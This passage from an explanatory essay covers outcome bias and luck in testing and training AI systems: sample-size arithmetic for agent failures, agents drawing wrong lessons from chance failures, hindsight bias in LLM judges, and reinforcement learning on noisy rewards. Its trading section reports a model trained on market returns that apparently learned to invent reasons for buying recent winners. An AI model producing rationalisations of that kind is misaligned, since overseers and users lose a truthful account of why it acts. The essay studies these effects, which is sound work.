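Stress tests can reveal a danger that doesn't show in a fund's returns, and LJM's apparently did. But they help only if somebody acts on the results, and they cover only the crises their designers thought to include. Investors could ask the fund for its results, or have an outsider run the tests on its actual positions.

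A limit on positions, such as a cap on the number of options a fund sells, works even if nobody predicts the crisis correctly. Lo's second fund would stay within that cap because it sells no options, so it is safer to limit how much the whole portfolio could lose if the market fell by, say, 30%. Any such limit will also rule out some good investments.

### What a clean record can establish

The same problem arises whenever someone tests for a rare failure and doesn't find one. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This is the basis of the statisticians' rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

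Three years without a loss rules out only a monthly risk of loss above about 8% for the example fund. The fund breaks even at a risk of 1 in 101, so an investor would need to see about 300 months, or 25 years, without a loss to be reasonably confident that it was worth buying. Even that calculation assumes each month is a separate test. If the market was calm the whole time, the record doesn't show how the fund would perform in a crash.

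Estimating a rare risk precisely takes longer still. Lo calculates that if a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, estimating that chance with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data.

The same arithmetic applies when developers test AI agents, which can delete files, send money or change software. An agent that completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious mistake could still make one in every 333 tasks. If customers gave it 100,000 tasks a day, it could make up to 300 serious mistakes a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million test tasks without a serious mistake.

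To provide that evidence, the test tasks have to resemble the ones the agent will face in use, including the unusual ones. Repeating the same few tasks isn't enough, because we would learn little from a thousand successful bookings of one flight about what the agent will do when a payment fails or a web page contains misleading instructions.

The number of trials needed depends on how much a failure would cost. Suppose an agent saves a company $2 per task, but a serious mistake costs $10,000. The agent is worth using only if it makes fewer than one such mistake in 5,000 tasks, and establishing that takes about 15,000 trials without a mistake. If the company limits the agent's access so that no mistake can cost more than $100, the break-even rate rises to one in 50, and about 150 trials without a mistake are enough.

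## Language models that judge decisions and write lessons from outcomes

Some AI agents change their behaviour after a single trial, even though developers may need thousands to measure how often an agent fails. After each task, these agents write a short lesson, save it, and read it before the next task. ReasoningBank, a published method for doing this, gives the model separate instructions for writing lessons after a success and after a failure. If the failure was only bad luck, the lesson could lead the agent to avoid a good choice.

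### The two-tool experiment

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this on 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recent runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In a sample task, the log lists 202 successes in 240 runs for the better tool (84%) and 145 in 240 for the worse one (60%). One more failure would leave the better tool with 202 in 241, still 84%.

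Each trial had three steps:

1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned it either a success or a temporary failure, such as a message that a server was unavailable.
2. A language model read about that run and wrote a lesson from it, using ReasoningBank's instruction with small changes.
3. A fresh session of the same model received the task, the full log, the result of the previous run and one saved note. It then named the tool it would use first.

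The note could be the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same choice with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki published the methods and analysis plan in advance, then collected 90,084 answers from 11 models. The table shows how often the fresh session named the worse tool:

| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With the lesson from the opposite result | With an irrelevant note |
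|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool, succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The failure and the lesson together caused the switch to the worse tool. Sessions that included the failure and an irrelevant note almost always kept the better tool. When sessions included the lesson but reported that the better tool had just succeeded, they named the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. A further test could use a note that repeats the failure without giving advice, to check whether the advice matters or only the second mention of the failure.

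In the sample task, an 11.6% chance of switching tools would lower the next run's chance of success from 84.2% to 81.4%. The loss is small for one run, but the agent could repeat it after every chance failure for as long as it keeps the lesson.

Some of the misleading lessons contained sensible advice that the next session misapplied. In one lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max recommended trying the other backup tool if the first one failed during a run. After reading this, the next session started a new run with the worse tool, even though failures were independent according to its log. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 described one failure in a lesson as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool.

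### When a failure is evidence of a current fault

Switching tools after a failure can be reasonable, even when the tool that failed is better overall. Suppose the better tool succeeds in 84% of runs and the worse one in 60%. Suppose also that half of the better tool's failures come from faults that persist into the next run, and the other half are one-off events. The better tool then fails because of a persistent fault in 8% of runs and works in about 91% of the rest. After a failure, there is a 50% chance that the fault is still there, so the tool's chance of working next time is at most about 46%, which is lower than the worse tool's 60%.

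This reasoning fails if each run is independent of the last. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that there had been no outages, that failures were independent one-off events, and that the next run had always started normally. In those tasks, the better tool's chance of success stays at 84% whatever happened in the last run, so switching away from it is a clear mistake.

The lesson increased choices of the worse tool by about 4 percentage points in these tasks and by about 18 points in tasks whose log didn't mention independence. Most of the effect therefore came from cases where a cautious agent might suspect a lasting fault. Even in those cases, the lesson added no evidence about the tools, and sessions with an irrelevant note rarely switched. But the fresh session was told only that its notes came from earlier runs and could have treated the lesson as a sign of further experience,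 so only the 4-point effect is plainly an error.

### Why lucky successes did less harm

After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lesson made almost no difference. In Baron and Hershey's card experiment, by contrast, people became more willing to trust a player whose mistake had turned out well.

One possible reason is the wording of ReasoningBank's instructions. After a failure, the model has to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent another failure, which implies that the attempt was flawed. After a success, nothing in the instruction conflicts with the log, which plainly favours the better tool. Another possible reason is that the agent in the scripted runs gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one. Nakayashiki did not test either explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a partial exception to the result. After a lucky success, it named the worse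 tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

### Differences between models and two rewritten instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two other instructions for writing lessons. Under the first, which added three sentences, the model was to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound on that information. In the second, Nakayashiki used the same wording for successes and failures and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change.

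This table gives the share of sessions that named the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

| Model | Original instruction | Single instruction | Added note on judging decisions | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
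| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |

Both changes helped on average. Among the six models with the largest effects, the added note clearly reduced the harm for three, and the single instruction did so for five. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The single instruction treated both outcomes alike and also gave an explicit option to change nothing, so either feature could explain its success.

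An instruction that stops a model from overreacting to bad luck might also stop it from learning that a tool no longer works. The experiment didn't test for this, because none of its failures came from a broken tool. A developer should therefore test the instruction on failures caused by bad luck and on failures caused by broken tools.

Each model wrote the lessons that its own sessions read, so the differences between models could come from the writing, the reading or both. Claude Opus 5.5 also did much of the experiment's design and analysis, which is a reason for some caution about the Claude models' good results. However, a fixed rule scored the answers, and the records are public.

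Agents that resist planted commands may still follow bad lessons. In another condition, the saved note was an order to use the worse tool, with no reason given. Kimi K3 never chose the worse tool in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 chose it in four. But both chose it more than 10% of the time after reading a lesson from a chance failure.

### Judging people's decisions after learning the outcome

Companies increasingly use language models to grade the work of people or other models, and developers use the scores as training rewards. Few studies seem to have tested directly whether outcomes bias these LLM judges. Research on them has mostly examined other biases, such as favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first. The two-tool experiment measured what an agent does next, not how it would grade the earlier decision.

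The closest evidence comes from legal judgments by much older models. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, ran two of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 Chat 70b and Gemini Pro. In the first, the model estimated the risk of an accident, learned whether the accident had happened, then estimated the risk again and rated the person's negligence, recklessness, blame and deserved punishment.

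A bad outcome raised all of these ratings for every model except Gemini Pro, for which only the estimates of risk changed significantly. The significant effects had a Cohen's d between 1.43 and 5.97, while the largest effect among people was 0.83.

These figures exaggerate the difference because the models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, which raises d. With the models' narrower spread, the raw gap behind a d of 0.83 would produce a d of about 1.5. That could explain the smallest of the models' effects but not the largest. Gemini Pro, the exception, gave only 28 valid answers in 100 attempts, so its result is weak evidence.

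In the second experiment, the models read both versions of the story before answering. GPT-4 then rated risk and negligence about the same in both, but still assigned more blame and punishment after the accident. The outcome's effect on Claude 2.1's negligence ratings shrank but stayed large, while most of its effects on Llama 2's ratings grew. Showing a judge both endings therefore doesn't reliably remove the bias. Current models are far more capable and may not behave like any of these four.

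### Estimating the earlier probability

Ratings of negligence and blame concern a person's decision. Other tests ask only how likely an event was, so they can detect hindsight bias but not outcome bias. In Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, models read about an everyday situation with two possible outcomes. There were 90 such situations, and the models answered four kinds of question about them:

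- how likely an outcome was, before learning what happened;
- how likely it had been, after learning that it happened;
- the same question, with an instruction to set the outcome aside;
- whether the outcome was true, after learning that it happened.

The right answer to the last question is close to 100%, while the second and third require the model to reconstruct an earlier state of knowledge. A researcher who doesn't separate these questions could mistake a correct update for hindsight bias. The situations also come from a public dataset, so a model may have seen them before, which makes it harder to attribute a change in its answers to hindsight alone.

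Jhang mainly tested whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduces several biases, including outcome bias. Of 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and in that case asking for five estimates made the answers worse. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues that found signs of hindsight in models' comparisons of medical timelines.

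### Hindsight in the case file

The material a judge or agent reads can also contain hindsight. Developers often test medical AI on cases rewritten from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. If the AI orders a test that nobody performed, a second model generates a plausible result, and that model has often been given the diagnosis.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, examined both routes using records of 27,489 emergency admissions. Telling the second model the diagnosis made almost no difference to how strongly its invented laboratory results pointed to the answer. The case text mattered much more. Four language models had to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for the same patients:

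| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Information recorded on arrival, plus medical history from before the admission | 25.4% |
| Summary written in the style of a benchmark | 39.7% |
| Patient history from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Removing the names of diagnoses from every version left the gaps unchanged. A summary can still contain a word that hints at the diagnosis, such as "melena" (black stools that bleeding in the gut can cause). Rewriting the arrival information as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so the gap was not mainly due to style.

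The gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because some of the extra detail in the summaries may have been available before the diagnosis. A doctor in the emergency department would have asked about recent symptoms, but the database has no record of that conversation from the time. The audit measured diagnostic accuracy rather than how anyone judged a decision, but the same problem would affect a judge. Deleting the last paragraph of a case doesn't remove all the hindsight if its writer chose the earlier details with the diagnosis in mind.

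### Judges that overlook bad steps

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and miss a bad decision because the result looks right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this among the known biases of LLM judges. It uses the term "fallacy oversight" for cases in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final answer is correct.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. In one kind of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. The customer gets the same reply as in a correct run, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply can't detect the fault.

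For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, a judge limited in this way flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had no ability to detect these faults. When the same model could read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It did less well when it could read every step but was told to judge only the reply, so the instruction mattered as well as the information.

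However, the step-by-step judge caught only 18% of the runs in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise. A developer who wants to catch faults in both the steps and the reply should ask about each separately. The judge was a small model with 14 billion parameters, so newer models may check replies better, but no model can detect a fault that leaves no evidence in its input.

Such faults may be common in medical AI. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital cases in stages, giving AI systems only the evidence available at each point. In cases from a Chinese teaching hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Many of the failures were delays or omissions, such as leaving out an urgent treatment. Scoring only the final diagnosis would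 have counted all of these runs as successes.

The judge in that audit knew each patient's final diagnosis, which can reveal dangers that doctors missed at the time but also makes hindsight bias more likely. To limit the bias, its instructions included four rules, such as judging each decision on the evidence then available and not penalising a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support. Doctors also rated a sample of the decisions, and the researchers used these ratings to correct the overall rates. But the doctors knew the diagnosis too, so their ratings could contain the same bias. Comparing them with ratings from people who didn't know the diagnosis would better measure how much hindsight contributed to the 55.2%.

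### Three ways to keep the outcome from influencing a judge

The most dependable remedy is to show the judge nothing that happened after the decision. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) graded customer-service and coding agents this way, giving the judge only the information the agent had at each step and the action it took next. The best judge agreed with human reviewers about 88% of the time on where the errors were and about 65% of the time on the reasons.

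These figures do not measure the benefit of withholding later steps, because there was no comparison with a judge that saw them. The human reviewers saw the later steps, so they may have had some hindsight bias. The case for this design is mainly logical, since a judge can't react to an outcome it neither sees nor guesses. However, the judge may lack useful evidence. In one example from the dataset, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step too early.

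Another option is to let a model consult a blinded copy of itself. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on decisions such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They compared a model's answers with and without knowledge of the person's race and gender. When they gave the informed model the answer of a copy that had not seen those details, it usually adopted that answer, and the significant racial and gender biases disappeared.

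The method worked less well in disputes where one side was the user. The models adopted the blinded copy's answer more often when it favoured the user, so some bias in the user's favour remained. A developer can avoid this by recording the blinded answer as the rating instead of letting the informed model overrule it. Christian and Mazor did not test the method on outcomes, but removing an outcome should be at least as easy as removing a person's gender if the case file can end at the decision.

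Telling a model to ignore what it knows has the weakest support. In the same study, such instructions somewhat reduced the average bias for or against particular groups, but moved individual answers further from the blinded ones. Without any such instruction, GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blinded answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds. The gap grew to 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when it was told to estimate what it would have decided without knowing them. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) similarly reports that neither an explicit warning nor a request to reason step by step reduced the influence of earlier grades on a judge's new score, although the test covered only one model on one task.

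In the two-tool experiment, the added note lowered choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. This is the best evidence in favour of instructions, and the only evidence here that involves chance outcomes. Such a note is worth including when a developer cannot hide the outcome, but hiding the outcome is better.

### Building and testing an outcome-blind judge

A developer can adapt the hospital review procedure by having one session of the judge rate the decision without the outcome and a separate session rate it with the outcome. The first session's file should leave out the final score, any earlier grades, and the steps after the decision. The second session can look for facts that the first one lacked, such as a check that the agent never performed. Unlike a human reviewer, the first session can't learn the outcome from a colleague.

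A language model may already have learned from its training data how a famous case ended. One trained on news reports will recognise the Seahawks' pass even if the file stops before the throw, and it may also have memorised past share prices. Invented cases or recent private ones are safer for testing.

Few studies have tested language models for outcome bias directly, though the test would be easy to run. A tester writes cases like the bypass operation, with the odds stated in full, and gives each one a good ending and a bad one. The model rates the two versions in separate sessions, and the average difference between the ratings measures its outcome bias. On Baron and Hershey's scale from 3 to −3, the students' average gap was 0.70. If a model's gap varied from case to case with a standard deviation of one point, 100 pairs would give a standard error of 0.1 for the average gap, enough to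 detect a much smaller bias than the students'.

The tester should also include cases where the decision itself differs, because a judge that gives every decision the same rating would show no outcome bias but couldn't tell good decisions from bad ones.

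## Training language models on noisy outcomes: when reward teaches judgment and when it teaches luck

When a training procedure overreacts to one lucky result, it changes how the model makes later decisions, while the same mistake by a judge produces only one bad rating. Many developers still reward outcomes because they are easy to record and harder to dispute than a judge's opinion. They can often do so safely, since luck that varies between attempts tends to cancel out over a whole training run.

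### Why luck can cancel out

Suppose a model chooses between a safe action that always earns a reward of 1 and a gamble that earns 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The gamble is the worse choice because its average reward is only 0.6.

The model picks action a with probability π(a), which depends on its internal numbers. Its reward is R = q(a) + ε, where q(a) is the action's average reward and ε is luck, which averages zero for each action. After each attempt, a policy gradient method adjusts the internal numbers by a small multiple of

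g = R ∇log π(a)

Here ∇log π(a) is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more probable. Averaged over actions and luck, the update is

E[g] = Σ π(a) q(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ q(a) ∇π(a) = ∇E[R]

Luck does not affect the average update because ε averages zero whichever action the model chooses. The average update therefore points in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

The table applies this to a model equally likely to choose either action. A positive update makes the gamble more likely next time.

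| What happens | Probability | Reward | Update | Update after subtracting the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model plays safe | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Model gambles and wins | 10% | 3 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Model gambles and loses | 40% | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **Average** | | **0.8** | **−0.1** | **−0.1** |
| **Variance** | | | **0.34** | **0.18** |

A winning gamble produces the largest update and moves the model toward gambling, but the average update moves it away. Over 1,000 attempts, the standard deviation of the average update is about 0.018, so lucky wins almost never outweigh the other attempts. Subtracting the average reward works like the control variates used in poker and nearly halves the variance.

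Independent luck therefore slows learning without changing its direction. The delay can be long because doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of attempts needed, as with poker hands.

### Forecasters trained on outcomes

Forecasting gives the best evidence that this works in practice. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions, including 10,000 from the prediction market Polymarket, and tested it on 1,265 later questions. Its average squared error was 0.190 when they combined seven of its forecasts, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which was probably at least ten times larger. Market prices had a lower error, 0.151.

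*AlphaBet* reports a similar gain for a newer model that also searches for its own evidence. Training on 1,028 events lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of later questions. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.771. The training events all came after the model's release, so their results could not have been in its original training data. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model by having it forecast events that have not happened yet. The system stores each forecast, then computes the reward and updates the model once the event is over.

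A model's forecasts can improve without its reasoning improving. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that the answer to a yes-or-no question gives little information about which searches or reasoning steps helped. They add that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

### A scaling step that rewards overconfidence

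The proof covers the plain update, but popular training methods change that update. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method Levy describes, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction is harmless, but the division can train a forecaster to exaggerate.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model makes two forecasts, 68% and 72%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.1024 and 0.0784, so the higher forecast's error is smaller by 0.024. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.4624 and 0.5184, so the lower forecast's error is smaller by 0.056. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these differences are equal, since 0.7 × 0.024 and 0.3 × 0.056 are both 0.0168. Over many such events they balance, so training doesn't push the model's forecasts away from 70% on average.

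Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so the higher forecast gets as much credit for a narrow win as the lower one gets for a wide win. The higher forecast wins 70% of the time, so training pushes the forecasts up. A prize for the best forecast creates much the same incentive.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in artificial and real data. In the artificial task, the model ended up giving a probability of 99% to everything more likely than not and 1% to everything less likely. For the real data, they trained a language model to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. With the division, its probabilities missed the actual frequencies by 29 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 without it. Its yes-or-no predictions were right about equally often, 67% and 68% of the time, so a developer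 who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Turtel and colleagues saw the same thing. With the division, 39.3% of one model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. But dropping the division sometimes led the model to write gibberish, until they added checks against it. According to *AlphaBet*, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one answer to another when there are more than two possible answers.

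### Copying only the winners

Some developers train a model to imitate its own best attempts. This discards the failures, which the proof above needs.

If a model tries a safe action with a reward of 1 100 times and a gamble 100 times, about 20 of the gambles will earn 3 and the other 80 will earn nothing. If the developer keeps only attempts that earned at least 2, all of them will be gambles. A model that copies them will gamble every time and earn 0.6 on average instead of 1. Collecting a million attempts would not help, because the filter would still keep only gambles.

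*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrated the problem in a family of methods that includes the Decision Transformer. These methods train a model to predict, from past attempts, which action came before a given total reward. The developer then asks for a high reward, and the model takes an action that tended to precede one.

Their simplest test has three actions, which appear equally often in the data. One always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that gives 1 half of the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses. A third of the attempts that received 1 were therefore lucky gambles. A model asked for a reward of 1 takes the gamble a third of the time, so its average reward is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

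Their fix, ESPER, labels each attempt with the average reward of a group of similar attempts instead of its own reward. The groups must depend on what the agent did and not on how chance events turned out. One neural network assigns attempts to groups, while a second tries to predict what the environment will do next. If knowing an attempt's group improves that prediction, the group contains information about chance events, and training penalises the first network. In the simple test, each group could hold all the attempts that took the same action, so every attempt that gambled would be labelled −2.5, whether it won or lost.

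ESPER earned the full reward of 1 in that test. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, it won 81% of games, against 70% for a standard method that estimates the average value of each action and 57% for the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer did no better with five million recorded steps than with 5% of them. But ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and training its two competing networks can be unstable.

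### Outcomes that are few, reused or linked

Even training that counts every attempt needs new events, because a model that sees the same ones repeatedly can score perfectly by memorising which of them happened, including the unlikely ones. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions after their answers were known led to severe overfitting.

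The same luck can also affect many outcomes at once. If n results have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. For 10,000 share purchases with a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. If most of the purchases made money because the market rose, training could teach a model to buy whatever it reads about. Subtracting the market's return removes the luck that affects all shares equally, but not the luck that affects only some of them, such as a good year for technology companies.

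The 3,965 training forecasts in *AlphaBet* likewise depend on only 1,028 events. Each forecast still gets a fair reward on average, and training on several dates per event worked better than training on one. But a surprise in one event affects several rewards at once, so the forecasts contain less independent evidence than the same number of forecasts about separate events would.

### Eight attempts with the same luck

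Giving attempts the same luck can help when they are compared with each other. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) tested this with a small model that handled requests such as refunds and address changes in a simulated office. The model attempted each task eight times. In the usual design, each attempt had its own random faults, such as a tool that stopped working. In the paired design, all eight attempts had the same schedule of faults.

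Sakib defines the luck share as

λ = σ²_env / (σ²_env + σ²_pol)

The first variance, σ²_env, measures how much the average reward differs between fault schedules. The second, σ²_pol, measures how much rewards differ among attempts under the same schedule. To estimate them, Sakib ran 16 tasks under eight schedules each, with eight attempts per schedule. The luck share was 33% to 38% before training and 44% to 53% afterwards. The remainder also includes some luck, because the model picks its words partly at random and a fault may ruin one attempt but not another.

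The difference between two attempts' rewards has a variance of 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol) if the attempts run on independent schedules and 2σ²_pol if they share one. If luck accounts for one third of the variance in reward, one comparison on a shared schedule is therefore as precise as 1.5 comparisons on independent schedules.

Grading errors cause a starker problem. Suppose all eight attempts are correct but the grader marks one of them wrong. The rewards are seven 1s and a 0, with an average of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.354. After scaling, the misgraded attempt gets an advantage of (0 − 0.875)/0.354 = −2.47, while each of the others gets +0.35, so the update strongly discourages a correct attempt. If the grader independently fails 10% of correct attempts, 57% of all-correct groups should have mixed grades, and in training 55.8% did. If the same grading error instead applies to every attempt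 in a group, all eight get the same grade and none is singled out.

Sakib preregistered a test of whether pairing helps the model learn. It had to raise the average success rate over the course of training by at least 3 percentage points, and the difference had to be positive in each of three pairs of runs. Pairing missed this standard for both kinds of noise:

| Paired design compared with independent design | Tool faults | Grading errors |
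|---|---|---|
| Average success during training | +3.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 95% interval | −0.4 to +7.8 | −2.9 to +3.3 |
| Individual pairs of runs | +5.4, −0.2, +5.9 | +0.1, +2.0, −1.3 |
| Final success rates | 66.8% against 61.8% | 89.4% against 88.0% |

The paired model finished ahead in all three pairs of runs with tool faults, which suggests a benefit, but three pairs are too few to establish one. When Sakib repeated one of the grading-error runs on different hardware, its average success during training was 5 points higher, a larger gap than any between the designs with grading errors. The grading errors seem to have done little lasting harm, since models trained without them finished at 89.9%. This fits the argument that random errors mainly slow learning.

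Better comparisons between attempts also don't guarantee a steadier update. The update multiplies each attempt's advantage by the direction that makes that attempt more probable, so its variance depends on how those directions relate to each other. In one of Sakib's examples, a model picks a right or wrong action at random eight times, and the grader fails 10% of the right ones. Pairing lowers the variance of the reward differences by 9% but makes the variance of the update 2.2 times as large. All the right attempts push in the same direction here, so losing one to a grading error changes the update little, but when they all share an error, the model learns nothing from the group.

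The office agent's correct attempts were more varied, and pairing lowered the variance of its plain update by 21% to 30% under grading errors and 40% to 63% under tool faults. But under tool faults, the model could learn nothing from more than half of the paired groups, because all eight attempts in each got the same reward. This happened in about 13% of the independent groups.

### Counterfactual credit assignment

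Pairing requires a simulator that can repeat its luck. Counterfactual credit assignment instead estimates what other actions would have earned under the luck that actually occurred, and subtracts their average from the reward. For the model that chooses equally often between the safe action and the gamble, the credits are:

| Would the gamble have won? | Average reward of the two actions | Credit for playing safe | Credit for gambling |
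|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (20%) | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| No (80%) | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The safe action's average credit is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.2, and the gamble's is −0.2, so training still favours the safe action. The variance of the update falls to 0.09, which is half the variance that remained after subtracting the plain average.

The credit from a single attempt is still a poor measure of a decision, and only the average over many attempts is a fair guide. The safe action loses credit whenever the gamble would have won, much as critics blamed the Seahawks for not calling a run they imagined would have scored.

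The method suits small trades because the returns on shares the model didn't buy are public. A hospital can't observe how a patient would have done under another treatment, so it would have to estimate this. The amount subtracted must also exclude anything the action influenced. If a large order pushes up a share's price, treating the rise as market luck would hide part of the order's effect. Sakib's proof that pairing does not bias the plain update relies on the same rule, that the amount subtracted may depend on the luck but not on the attempt's own choices.

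### Training on market returns

Trading combines most of these difficulties. In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write an investment report that ends with one of five ratings, from strong sell to strong buy. To set the correct rating, they took the share's returns over the following 3, 7 and 15 days, divided each by its recent volatility, and combined them with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The top 15% of results for each share count as strong buys and the bottom 3% as strong sells. Dividing by volatility keeps a few volatile periods from dominating the labels, but a well-argued rating still scores badly if unexpected news moves the price the other way.

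The training also rewards clear structure and claims supported by quotations. In the last step, however, the model trains again on its own reports that predicted the right direction. This filter is less dangerous than the one in the gambling example, because every correct prediction counts equally and good reasoning should lead to correct predictions more often. But it still keeps reports that were right by luck and discards well-reasoned ones that turned out wrong.

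In a backtest from June to August 2024, the model returned an average of 5.0% across five shares and an index fund, compared with 3.2% for GPT-4.1. Its Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.86 to 2.72, but an annualised Sharpe ratio measured over three months has a standard error of about 2, so luck could explain any one of them. Xiao and colleagues say they excluded this period from training, but their data run from January 2024 to May 2025, so the model may have learned from later months which companies did well. They acknowledge that training on large companies in a rising market biased the model towards buying.

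Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, tried to keep lucky trades from reinforcing bad reasoning. Their model reads the day's news and picks Chinese shares. Its market reward, r, is the return over the next ten days beyond that of the index. An LLM judge reads the relevant passages and scores whether they support the reasoning, whether the picks follow from the reasoning, and whether the picks fit the evidence. The average of these scores, s, runs from 0 to 1. They compared three rewards:

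- **Market only:** r.
- **Fixed bonus:** r + 2s.
- **Scaled:** r × (0.5 + s) after a gain and r × (2 − s) after a loss.

Under the scaled reward, a 4% gain counts as 6 with perfect reasoning and 2 with the worst, while a 4% loss counts as −4 and −8 respectively. Multiplying r by s would not work, because a reasoning score of zero would cancel the penalty for a loss. When Sun and colleagues tried this, the reasoning score averaged 0.71 on profitable trades and 0.58 on losing ones, presumably because the model could sometimes tell when a loss was likely.

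The table shows results for July to October 2025. All the training used Chinese data.

| Reward | Return in China | Reasoning score in China | Return in the US | Reasoning score in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Market only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Fixed bonus | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Scaled | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

Rewarding returns alone raised profits in China but halved the reasoning score. Sun and colleagues think the model learned to buy recent winners and invent reasons for doing so. Training with the scaled reward produced about the same return and a far better reasoning score, but that score is weak evidence of better judgment because the training rewarded it directly.

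In the US, the untrained model earned the most, so none of the rewards taught a skill that clearly transferred. The scaled reward beat the market-only reward by less than one and a half standard errors across five training runs. All five runs traded through the same four months, so the standard error doesn't account for luck in which months were used.

The scaled reward may also encourage gambling. When the reasoning score is perfect, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and losses by 1. A bet with an even chance of gaining or losing 4% then earns an average reward of +1, and the same bet at 10% earns +2.5, although neither makes money on average. Gains and losses count equally only when the reasoning score is 0.75. In China, the largest fall in value was 12.0% under the scaled reward and 10.9% under the market-only reward. But the fall was almost as large under the fixed bonus as under the scaled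 reward, so these results do not confirm that scaling encourages gambling.

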